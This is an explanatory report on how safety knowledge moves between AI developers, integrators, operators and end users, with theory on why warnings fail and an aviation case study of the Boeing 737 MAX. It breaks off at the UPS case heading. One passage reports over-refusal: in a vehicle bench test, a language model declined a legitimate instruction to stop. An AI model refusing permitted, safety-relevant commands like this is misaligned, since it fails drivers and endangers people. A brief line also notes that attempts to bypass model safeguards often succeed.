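# Communication between the developers, integrators and users of safety-critical AI systems

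## Who builds, integrates and runs an AI system, and what each knows

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft's flight controls or an infusion pump, is one whose failure can injure people or damage the environment. Some of these systems now use AI. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) lists driverless cars, self-piloted inspection drones and programs that interpret medical images. One organisation rarely both makes and runs such a system. More often, one company trains the AI, another builds a product around it and a third uses the product, so the knowledge needed to keep people safe is split among them.

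### Four roles

The *developer* builds an AI model or component. The *integrator* fits it into a larger system for a particular use, such as a car or a hospital's records software. The *operator*, such as an airline, hospital or water utility, runs the finished system. The *end user*, such as a pilot or a nurse, works with it. Other writers divide these roles differently, and statutes use their own terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for whoever adapts a model to a use, and adds a "recipient", who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. Patients and pedestrians are usually recipients.

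Firms often hold several of these roles at once, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which traced ties between about 9,700 organisations through more than 13,000 public documents. The study also found that loops are common, for instance where data from users goes back to improve a model. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not cover private deals, so the map is presumably least complete for operators.

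A fault in one OpenAI model could reach hundreds of operators through a single integrator, Abridge. OpenAI develops *general-purpose models*, meaning models built for many tasks and supplied to many integrators. In January OpenAI (2026) reported that thousands of organisations had set up its programming interface for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. One of them is Abridge, whose software turns the conversation between clinician and patient into a medical note and brings up relevant evidence during the visit. *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026), published in April, describes Abridge's tests of the model, then OpenAI's newest, for both tasks. Abridge reports more than 300 health systems as customers and over 100 million conversations a year. OpenAI is the developer here, Abridge the integrator, each health system an operator and each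 clinician an end user. Abridge also trains its own models and is the developer too for the features that run on them.

### What each party knows

The developer knows what data went into the model, how the training went, which tests the model failed and what the next version will change. Integrators may get little of this information. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, report that companies fitting language models into vehicles have minimal access to the models' technical specifications. A carmaker could previously require a supplier to follow set practices from data collection through to testing, but it cannot require this of a large laboratory that trained a model for general use. *We're Not Done Yet*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the same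 problem in government purchasing, where the vendor keeps its training and validation processes private unless the contract requires it to disclose them.

Testing reveals some of what the developer does not pass on. Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken words into vehicle commands, with four language models and 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. The team links this to over-refusal, a tendency to decline legitimate requests that comes from the general-purpose model and is an annoyance in a chat window. Some models answered in under a tenth of a second, but others took many seconds, far too long for steering. The bench test was meant to show that such failures exist, and it did not estimate how often they would happen on a road.

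The integrator knows the surrounding system, including its sensors, data feeds and interfaces, and what happens when the model gives no answer. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that integrators may also control the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that prompts, document retrieval, tool interfaces and users' workflows shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from them. Abridge's tests are consistent with this. Asawa and colleagues found that giving the older GPT-5.2 more tools for retrieving medical evidence did not meaningfully increase how much of the expected clinical content its answers covered, and adjustments that improved completeness often made answers less faithful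 to the conversation. The extra tools did help GPT-5.5. These are a launch partner's own results and flatter both Abridge and the model's developer, but a developer testing the model alone would not have had them.

The operator of an AI system knows the site where it runs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, covers AI in the computers that control physical plant such as dams and water treatment works. Good training data for such places has to include rare, safety-related cases, and the guidance says that capturing them takes the operator's expertise, because the equipment is often old, proprietary or one of a kind. It also warns that a change in a production process can make a model less accurate. The operator makes such changes, and the developer may never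 hear of them.

End users know how many alarms sound at once on a bad day, how much time there is to check an answer, and which workarounds (unofficial steps that get the job done in spite of the system) have become routine. Developers see false alarms as an error rate, but in a control room, according to CISA, false alarms also add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further human error.

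Sometimes only one party can see a problem that started with another. Ryan and colleagues analyse an AI tool that estimates whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. It was trained on records that many clinics had kept over many years, and those records had more gaps for patients from deprived areas. The tool may therefore perform worse for these patients, and those whose high risk it misses could go untreated. The developer can see the gaps and partly correct for them, but the clinic is better placed to say whether they come from poor access to care or from the way it collects data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes more generally that nobody in the chain can see all of the system's workings.

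### Assumptions of use, hazard logs and safety cases

Safety engineers have long had ways to record what one party needs another to know. The simplest is the *assumption of use*, a condition that must hold in service for the developer's safety claims to be valid. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of an image classifier whose developer assumed good lighting, perhaps because of the sensors or the training data. If the classifier is used in low light, its classifications may no longer meet their safety requirements. Because the developer knows about the assumption but the operator knows whether the system is used after dark, the guidance calls for recording the assumption and checking throughout operation that it still holds.

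Writing a complete list of such assumptions is hard even for simple parts. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) recall doing a similar analysis for a flat electric motor. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer can hardly list the assumptions that matter without hearing from the people who intend to use it.

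A *hazard log* is a running record of known hazards, the controls on each and who is responsible for them. An entry for the image classifier might list a missed pedestrian at dusk as the hazard, a light sensor that returns the task to a human as the control, and the operator as the person responsible for testing the sensor.

The *safety case* draws on such records. McDermid and colleagues define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a stated setting. A broad claim ("the system is acceptably safe") breaks down into smaller ones ("the software tests are complete"), each with its own evidence, and a regulator or independent assessor reviews the whole case. A safety case can also transfer duties between organisations. In England, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer of a health IT system must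 share its safety case report with the organisation that deploys it. The report includes any risk controls that the manufacturer has transferred to that organisation, which must then assess the local risks itself.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that a third party may update an AI system's underlying model outside the system owner's direct control. A safety case describes a fixed configuration, so after such an update it no longer describes the system in use.

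### The stages of a system's life

Published lifecycles differ in where they make the cuts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, an international standard, runs from inception through design, verification, deployment and monitoring to retirement, while CISA works with four stages. Where several organisations share the work, integration and change each deserve a stage of their own, since both can move responsibility or new information from one company to another. That gives eight:

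- Concept: the parties decide what the system is for and whether AI suits the job.
- Requirements: they set out what it must do, under what conditions, and what it must never do.
- Development: the developer trains and tests the model or component.
- Integration: the integrator fits it into the larger system and tests the two together.
- Release: someone with the authority to do so approves the system for use.
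- Operation: end users work with it, and the operator monitors it.
- Change: a party alters the model, the surrounding system or the way people use it.
- Retirement: the operator withdraws the system and deals with whatever depended on it.

With general-purpose models, the developer has often finished training before a hospital or carmaker has even a concept, so the requirements of any one use come too late to influence the model. During operation and change, operators and end users build up *operating experience*, which is what they learn about the system in service, including faults and near misses.

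### Notification, consultation and joint decision

Suppose a developer plans to replace the model behind a hospital product. In *notification*, the developer tells the integrator about the change, for example by sending the date and a list of changes, and need not wait for an answer. In *consultation*, the developer presents the plan to the integrator before settling it, then considers and answers the reply, but still makes the decision. In a *joint decision*, the replacement goes ahead only if both agree.

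Existing guidance contains something close to notification, consultation and joint decision. CISA wants AI vendors to disclose any indication that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which is notification. MITRE's *Hold AI to a Higher Standard* says end users should be able to offer suggestions early enough for developers to build them in. This is close to consultation, but it includes no duty to answer. The same page raises the possibility of giving affected communities a vote on what counts as success for an algorithm, which is close to joint decision. A separate lesson on letting users adjust an AI's settings after release warns that people who control settings they do not understand may gain only an illusion of control, or pick the option that produces the answer they wanted.

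Consultation becomes *mandatory* when a law, contract or standard requires it and attaches a consequence to skipping it. One way to require it is a *gate*, a point that a project may not pass until named parties have answered. These parties need not have a veto, because the developer can consider an objection and overrule it with reasons. A gate requires more than the charts in which project managers mark who is "consulted" and who is "informed" about each task. Ryan and colleagues find those charts too coarse for the complicated supply chains of machine learning.

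### Where the proposal comes from

MITRE's "AI Fails" project collects cases in which automation went wrong and draws lessons for developers. In several cases, a central problem was that people lacked information about the system they were using. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had a manual that left out a piece of flight software. MITRE recommends that developers fill in standard templates recording their assumptions and the intended uses of their data and models. It also says that "the documentation process should require recurring conversations with a diverse team," because end users, lawyers and policymakers ask questions that would not occur to the developers. A record of those discussions keeps the next team from repeating old mistakes. MITRE also advises developers to tell potential users about limitations as soon as they find them, rather than waiting for a periodic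 review.

This advice comes from cases, many of them about parole, visas or schools, where the harm was not physical. Each organisation can decide how to carry it out, perhaps by adding to the user interviews and quality reviews it already holds. The advice is mainly for developers, and a chain with a separate integrator and operator also raises the question of who must arrange the conversation.

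McDermid and colleagues, who approach the problem from engineering, separate *upstream* safety, which concerns the model itself, from *downstream* safety, which concerns the system in its place of use. (Cen and colleagues use the same two words for positions in the supply chain.) Upstream work tests capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone mount a cyber-attack, while downstream work starts from the hazards of a particular setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, but in a factory the same robot may most need a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. The two fields' figures are barely comparable. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours. In the model evaluations that the paper looked at, attempts to get round safeguards succeeded tens of per cent of the time,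 and how serious that is depends on how the model is used.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers describe the general ways their models go wrong, called deviation classes, and that downstream engineers work out what each would mean in their own setting. One class is distributional shift, where conditions in service differ from those in the training data. If a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, the engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects the distance at which the car can detect them. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and leave the method to future research. Even so, the example requires knowledge from both parties, because a developer's general warning about distributional shift doesn't cover German road signs, and engineers who know those signs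 can't tell what the model learned from the French ones.

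## Theories of why safety information stops between organisations

The engineers who take a self-driving car from France to Germany and the developer of its model would both gain from talking. Safety engineering, economics, the philosophy of language and the study of organisations offer explanations of why they might not talk, or why talking might not help. These explanations lead to different remedies. For example, regular feedback does little if the developer already knows of a fault and saves money by keeping quiet.

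### Mental models that drift apart

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) distinguishes the designer's mental model, the operator's mental model and the actual system. The designer forms a model before the system is built, so it consists of ideals and averages. For example, a designer may assume an average closing time for a valve, while each real valve closes a little faster or slower. The operators' training and written procedures are then based on the designer's model. As the system changes, the procedures always lag behind it.

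Operators learn how the system currently behaves by trying things, and they depart from the written procedure when workload or time pressure makes it necessary. Leveson cites studies that found this even in nuclear power plants. People regard the departure as good work if the operator's understanding of the system is more accurate than the designer's, but often blame the operator if it is less accurate. Either way, the designer learns nothing from the departure unless someone reports it.

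In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies this account to AI and adds that people outside the control room also form mental models of automated systems and come to depend on them. He proposes that all these people periodically compare and update their mental models, with the help of audits, incident investigations and reporting systems. The AI counterpart of the valve's average closing time might be an AI model's average test score, which can hide poor results for one hospital's patients. A developer can also replace an AI model overnight, much faster than a hospital can retrain its nurses.

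If this account is right, mismatches should build up the longer the parties go without speaking, and jump whenever one of them changes something. The remedy is scheduled feedback in both directions, with an extra exchange at each change. However, the theory fits almost any accident after the event, since somebody nearly always believed something false. Leveson similarly argues that gaps between procedure and practice almost never lead to trouble, and look like causes only once something has gone wrong. To test the theory fairly, researchers would also need to look for mismatches in systems that had no accident.

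### Components analysed without a use

Some misunderstandings begin before the system exists, when a supplier analyses a component without knowing how it will be used. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that might drive one wheel or a whole axle. ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". To extend their example, suppose the motor cuts out on the road. A car with one motor driving the whole rear axle loses power and slows down, but a car with a separate motor for each rear wheel may pull to one side. A supplier that had pictured only the axle arrangement would record "loss of drive" as the consequence. It would probably not record its assumption of one motor per axle, because nobody there would have noticed making it.

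Engineers use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to catch such problems. For each flow in a system, they ask what would happen if it were missing, arrived when it wasn't wanted, was too large, or was the wrong thing. McDermid and colleagues propose adapting the method to general-purpose models. The developer could report how often an output goes missing, but only the integrator could identify the effect, such as a blank chat window or a car that fails to respond to the word "stop".

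Knowledge of the intended use also gets lost before it reaches the people who write the software. In Leveson's example, an autopilot expert decides how the autopilot should work and explains this to a software engineer, who knows software but not autopilots. She calls this extra step of communication the source of the most serious problems with software. At one chemical plant, nobody told the programmers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought the order did not matter.

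As evidence, Leveson cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study covers only two spacecraft, and because testing caught these errors, it is better evidence of where dangerous errors start than of how often they go undetected. Dobbe extends the argument to outsourced software, though Leveson's extra step can also occur within a single company.

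If the out-of-context explanation is right, assumptions of use will go unstated most often where a component has many possible uses, which makes general-purpose models the worst case. An integrator may not know that two models share an origin. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so a second model that checks the first may miss the same things. The remedy is for the integrator to describe the intended use early, and for the developer to reply with the relevant assumptions, known failures and shared components. This helps when at least one party has the missing knowledge, or when they can work it out together. Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do. In that case, the parties also need tests in the real setting.

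### The disclosure condition

A developer may also know about a danger, understand who needs to hear of it, and keep quiet because a warning costs too much. Suppose that the warning costs the developer *c*, including staff time and lost sales, and lowers the probability of an accident by *d*. The accident would cause a loss *L*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of it. On average, then, warning saves the developer *s* × *d* × *L*, and it will warn unprompted only if

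*s* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Society as a whole saves *d* × *L*, so it gains from the warning whenever

*d* × *L* > *c*.

A developer that considers only its own costs will not give warnings that meet the second condition but fail the first, even though they are worth giving. The expected benefit of these warnings, *d* × *L*, lies between *c* and *c*/*s*.

A warning that costs $200,000 and lowers the probability of a $1 billion accident by 0.001 prevents an expected loss of $1 million, so society gains a net $800,000. If the developer pays for the warning but bears only a tenth of the loss, it spends $200,000 to save $100,000. It would gain from warning only if it bore more than a fifth of the loss. At a tenth, it would withhold any $200,000 warning that prevented less than $2 million of expected loss.

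The real gap is probably wider, because not all of *c* is a cost to society. Bad news about a product reduces demand and the price the firm can charge (Polinsky and Shavell 2006, *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*). If $150,000 of the $200,000 is profit that moves to a safer competitor, the warning costs society only $50,000, but the developer still counts the full $200,000.

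**Liability** raises *s* by an amount that depends on how a court divides the blame. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a US jury found the airline 75% responsible, the navigation-data supplier Jeppesen 17% and the equipment maker Honeywell 8%. With those shares, the warning in the example would save a data supplier $170,000 and an equipment maker $80,000, so neither would spend $200,000 on it. One company holding both shares would save $250,000 and would warn. Splitting work among more suppliers can therefore prevent a warning even when their total liability stays the same. Leveson calls the jury's division arbitrary, and a firm deciding whether to warn has to guess such a division years ahead. A firm also can't pay more than it has, so an uninsured developer with $20 million in assets bears at most 2% of a $1 billion loss. Liability can also raise *c*,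 because a written warning may later be used to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

**Secrecy** discourages disclosure in two ways. A warning that reveals how a model works may help competitors, which raises the developer's cost of disclosure, *c*. If outsiders cannot trace an accident to the model, the developer bears a smaller share of the loss, *s*. At a share of 0.02, the warning that costs the developer $200,000 would have to prevent more than $10 million of expected loss for the developer to gain from giving it. Legal protection for disclosed information would lower *c*.

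**Reputation** can encourage or discourage warnings. A public warning may frighten customers, but so may learning that a company hid something. Suppose discovery would cost the developer in the worked example $50 million in business. A 0.2% chance of discovery would then add $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, so the developer would be better off warning if it thought the chance was higher than that. This incentive exists only if customers can find out, so secrecy also weakens it.

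Penalising firms for withholding safety information can discourage them from gathering it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that firms investigate the risks of their products more when they may keep bad results to themselves. For example, a safety test might cost $50,000 and have an 80% chance of a good result, which would bring in $100,000 of extra profit, and a 20% chance of a bad one, which would cost the firm $300,000 if published. The firm expects to gain $30,000 from testing if it may hide a bad result but to lose $30,000 if it must publish, so a duty to disclose would lead it not to test. (This assumes that buyers cannot tell a firm that hid a bad result from one that never ran the test.) In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the extra testing can make voluntary disclosure better for society than mandatory disclosure, both where firms have no liability and where they are liable only for negligence.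 Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, the two disclosure rules have the same result. A duty on AI developers to disclose should therefore come with a duty to test.

Operators weigh the same costs and benefits when they decide whether to report a near miss. If 300 hospitals use a product and benefit equally from a report, the hospital that files it gets only 1/300 of the benefit. A report that takes $2,000 of staff time would have to prevent at least $600,000 of expected harm across all 300 for that hospital to break even. Individuals also have their own reasons not to report, and Dobbe lists confusing forms, a lack of follow-up, and fear that the report will be used against them or someone else.

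The dollar figures here are invented, but the jury's percentages come from one real case. In practice *d* is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on how people use the system, which the developer may not know. It also depends on whether recipients act on the warning. If half of the operators would ignore it, *d* roughly halves, and the developer has less reason to send it.

### Conversations that fail

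A warning can be sent and still do no good. The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation depends on cooperation, and that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims. They say as much as the listener needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly. These maxims can also be used to test safety communication.

The developer of a tool for reading chest scans might send hospitals this notice: "Sensitivity for small nodules on low-dose scans is 0.81 in version 3 (previously 0.94)." The notice is accurate, and another developer would understand it at once, but a hospital manager may not know that sensitivity is the share of real cases the tool finds, or whether the hospital's scans count as low-dose. A better notice would give the same facts about the model by saying that, on scans below a stated dose, the new version misses about 19 small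 nodules in 100, where the old one missed 6. It would also say that a radiologist should read all such scans without relying on the tool.

The maxims can conflict. If the developer attached its full test report, it would be truthful and thorough, but the one fact that mattered might be hard to find. Relevance depends on the recipient's work, which the sender may know little about. The recipient therefore needs a chance to ask questions, which consultation provides but notification alone does not. If this explanation is right, warnings should fail most often between people with very different training, and rewording a warning or discussing it briefly should help even when this adds no new facts.

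People can misunderstand safety information because they mean different things by "safe". Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles*, note that engineers use the word to mean the absence of unreasonable risk, while the public may expect no deaths. They propose keeping one detailed safety argument and deriving a different document from it for each audience. Company decision-makers would get a release document setting out the remaining risk, the public would get a safety report, and certifiers would get a case showing that the vehicle meets the relevant standards. Each version should preserve what the original says about risk, but they leave the question of how to manage the uncertainty added by the translation for future work. The documents also carry information from the manufacturer to readers, who would need another way to send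 questions back.

Grice's maxims assume that speakers cooperate, but a developer that loses money by giving a warning may not. It can keep to the letter of the maxims with a notice that contains only true sentences but omits the important information. The purpose of the exchange also matters. Loba and colleagues give the public safety report two aims: educating people about the vehicle's limitations and promoting acceptance. A company could serve the second aim by saying less about the limitations, whereas a hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs information that could lead it to reject the system.

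### Conway's law

People who are willing to share safety information and able to explain it still need a channel for doing so. Conway (1968) argued that organisations design systems that copy their own communication structures. He reasoned that two components work together only if their designers agreed on how to connect them, so there will be no working connection where the designers never talk. For example, if a model's developer has no contact with a hospital's nurses, the finished product may have no button for telling the developer that an answer was wrong. Components whose designers never talk may still have hidden dependencies, and Colfer and Baldwin (2016) note in *The mirroring hypothesis* that these can make a system break down.

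*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) is the best test of Conway's law. It compared open-source programs, written by scattered volunteers, with programs of the same type written mostly by small teams working closely together. The programs were financial software, word processors, spreadsheets, operating systems and databases. For each program, the study calculated the share of files that a change to one randomly chosen file could affect. This counted indirect dependencies, so if file A relies on file C and C relies on file E, a change to E might affect A.

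Conway's law predicts that scattered volunteers will write code in more independent pieces, and the open-source program was more modular in all five types of software compared. A change could reach 8% of the files in the open-source financial program, against 47% in its counterpart. The relative difference was smallest for the spreadsheets, at 24% and 54%. If the two kinds of organisation were equally likely to produce the more modular program, this result would occur only about 3% of the time.

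These results support a link between the structure of an organisation and that of its product, but they don't establish which causes the other. MacCormack and colleagues did not measure how much the programmers talked to each other, and they chose only large, successful open-source projects. Perhaps volunteer projects succeed only when the code is already divided into separate pieces. They also did not study accidents.

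Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies. Of those that described industries and firms, 70% strongly supported a match between organisational ties and technical dependencies, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. Among descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of them about software, 56% found no such match. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that digital tools let people coordinate in ways that firms traditionally could not. The law is therefore better read as a strong tendency within and between firms than as a rule for everyone who designs a system.

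Company boundaries seem to affect whether communication follows technical dependencies. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) studied a jet engine project in which communication generally followed the connections between parts. According to MacCormack and colleagues' summary, it was less likely to do so where a dependency crossed an organisational or system boundary. They also mention a car project in which teams whose communication matched the technical connections produced the better-quality subsystems. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, which examined 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning firms, found that firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely connected components, provided the design was stable.

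When an integrator uses a general-purpose model through a programming interface, the integrator and the developer are loosely connected by design, because the integrator can use the model without speaking to the developer. This saves effort as long as the interface captures everything that matters. However, a new version of the model can behave differently even if the interface stays the same, and the integrator then needs to talk to the developer, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

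Conway's law suggests setting up communication channels before the design is fixed, including one between the developer and the operator, who may have no contract with each other. Colfer and Baldwin describe two other ways to address the problem. Firms that assemble complex systems can learn much more than their own tasks require, and companies can build long-term relationships that support close technical work with each other.

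### Four points of failure

Safety information can fail to protect people at four points. A warning is *not sent* if the party with the relevant knowledge never passes it on. It is *not understood* if the recipient cannot tell what it means for their own system. It is *not acted on* if the recipient understands it but carries on as before. Operating experience is *not sent back* if what operators and end users learn about the system never reaches the integrator or developer.

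| Point of failure | Explanations that fit | Remedies that follow |
|---|---|---|
| A warning is not sent | Silence is cheaper; the developer does not know the use; no channel exists | A penalty for silence, with a duty to test; early talks about intended uses; a named contact |
| A warning is not understood | The message breaks Grice's maxims; sender and recipient picture the system differently | Wording suited to the recipient; a chance to ask questions |
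| A warning is not acted on | Acting costs the recipient more than it saves the recipient; the warning conflicts with the recipient's experience | A duty to answer and give reasons; a check on what was done |
| Operating experience is not sent back | The reporter bears the cost and others get the benefit; people fear blame; no channel exists | Easy reporting with follow-up and protection; regular reviews of how people use the system |

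The disclosure condition helps to explain why organisations fail to act on warnings, as well as why they fail to pass them on. An airline that grounds its aircraft after a warning pays for the cancelled flights, while passengers and insurers share in the benefit. The airline may judge, correctly from its own point of view, that it is cheaper to keep flying.

Fixing one failure may achieve little if the others remain. Suppose developers send 80% of the warnings they should, and recipients understand 80% of those and act on 80% of the ones they understand. Recipients then act on about 51% of the warnings that developers should have sent. A law that made developers send every warning would raise this only to 64%.

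Those percentages are made up, and theory cannot supply real ones. The disclosure condition gives the point below which a developer benefits from staying silent, but not how many warnings fall below it. From outside, a missing warning looks the same whether the developer hid the danger, did not see that it mattered or had nobody to tell. Distinguishing these cases requires records of who knew what and when. Estimating how often each failure occurs also requires a count of the warnings that got through and worked, which accident files alone seldom contain.

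## Aviation accidents and incidents in which a warning did or did not get through

Aviation investigators can often establish who knew what and when, because they can read internal emails and maintenance logs and question witnesses under oath. The public record is good enough to trace the warnings in three recent cases: the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the loss of a UPS cargo jet in November 2025, and the urgent repair of thousands of Airbus A320s later that month. In each, the manufacturer had the kind of knowledge that an AI developer and integrator would have, and the end users included mechanics as well as pilots. None of the faulty parts used machine learning, and one was a steel bearing, but in each case people had to learn of a fault from another organisation and decide how seriously to take it.

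### Advisory letters and binding directives

A manufacturer that finds a fault in aircraft already in service can tell airlines in several ways. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists at least eight kinds of message from manufacturers or regulators in the glossary of its hearing agenda, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026). A *service letter* comes from the manufacturer and is advisory. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), manufacturers typically use service letters for informational updates and keep service bulletins and alert service bulletins for more serious problems. An *airworthiness directive* comes from a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and an airline must act on it to keep its aircraft airworthy, as FLYING's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash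 Hearing* explains.

A service letter notifies the airline but does not require it to act. The airline can also infer from the type of message how worried the manufacturer is, so a serious fault described in a service letter is likely to look minor.

If an aircraft manufacturer adds a recommended check only to the maintenance manual, the check may never appear on a mechanic's list of jobs. The manual describes how to do each check, but airlines use a separate maintenance planning document to help decide which checks to schedule and how often.

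### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people aboard. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by pushing the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records.

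Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing first designed the software for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn, and later adapted it to stop the nose from pitching up at low speed. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the system. In a covering letter, the team's chair, Christopher Hart, says the system went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". He asks whether inadequate communications were partly why nobody dealt with the possible side effects, but does not answer.

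The certification rules made those effects easier to miss. The FAA had approved the original 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as a new version of it, so Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. The joint review team found that Boeing and the FAA followed this rule, but that the rule does not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interact. Reuters quoted a related finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. An analysis of MCAS in fast, tight turns could not show what it might do just after takeoff.

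The FAA knew too little about MCAS to correct this. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the joint review concluded that the agency could not have properly assessed Boeing's certification plans for the software. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that the review also found Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately.

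The cost of training helps to explain why Boeing told regulators and pilots so little. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that certifying the MAX as a variant of the existing 737 spared airlines expensive simulator sessions. According to an email a Boeing employee wrote in June 2013, staff at an internal meeting on MCAS planned to describe the software as part of an existing function, called speed trim, to avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed with the plan. In the disclosure condition, the cost of fully describing MCAS, *c*, was high.

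Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, probably because including a new system would have invited questions about training. Yet it relied on pilots to correct any malfunction of MCAS, which most of them did not know existed. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA or airlines, and no rule required it to, a gap that Congress addressed after the crashes. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings, but did not pass them to the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes.

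The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, and an alert called AOA Disagree should appear when their readings differ. The FAA had certified this alert as a standard feature, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing knew this, told neither the FAA nor pilots, and kept delivering aircraft with the fault. A working alert would have drawn attention to the sensors, but it may not have saved either flight, because pilots who had never heard of MCAS had little reason to connect a sensor disagreement with a nose that kept dropping.

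Information also failed to pass between two Lion Air crews. On the evening before the crash, MCAS pushed the nose of the same aircraft down on a flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS was adjusting. They landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded warnings about airspeed and altitude, but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the switches. The next crew therefore lacked the information most likely to help them. The captain may just have left this out, but he also didn't have a name for what he had experienced.

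Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It required airlines to update the flight manual with a procedure for handling a stabiliser that moves when it should not. Four months later, the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. The directive was binding, but it left the software unchanged and again relied on pilots to diagnose a malfunction within seconds while several alarms were active. The joint review recommended that the FAA re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots can do this.

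In the MAX case, the main failure was that Boeing did not warn the FAA or pilots. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations. Others have blamed the airlines. A Florida repair firm had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the firm's certificate. Investigators rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor's installation, because they showed a different aircraft. Poor maintenance would help explain why a sensor failed, but not why Boeing kept quiet about the software that relied on it. Critics also questioned the pilots' skill, though three of the four had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours.

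The sources also disagree about motive. The committee describes a "culture of concealment", while Barkett and colleagues see the case as an example of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. The 2013 email supports the committee's view, at least for the decision about what to call MCAS, because it shows staff weighing the consequences of describing the system fully. The expansion of MCAS looks more like gradual drift, with each change seeming acceptable when Boeing made it. A penalty for withholding information might have prevented concealment, but preventing drift called for a new review of the whole system, with pilots and the FAA, each time Boeing gave the software more power.

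### UPS Flight 2976

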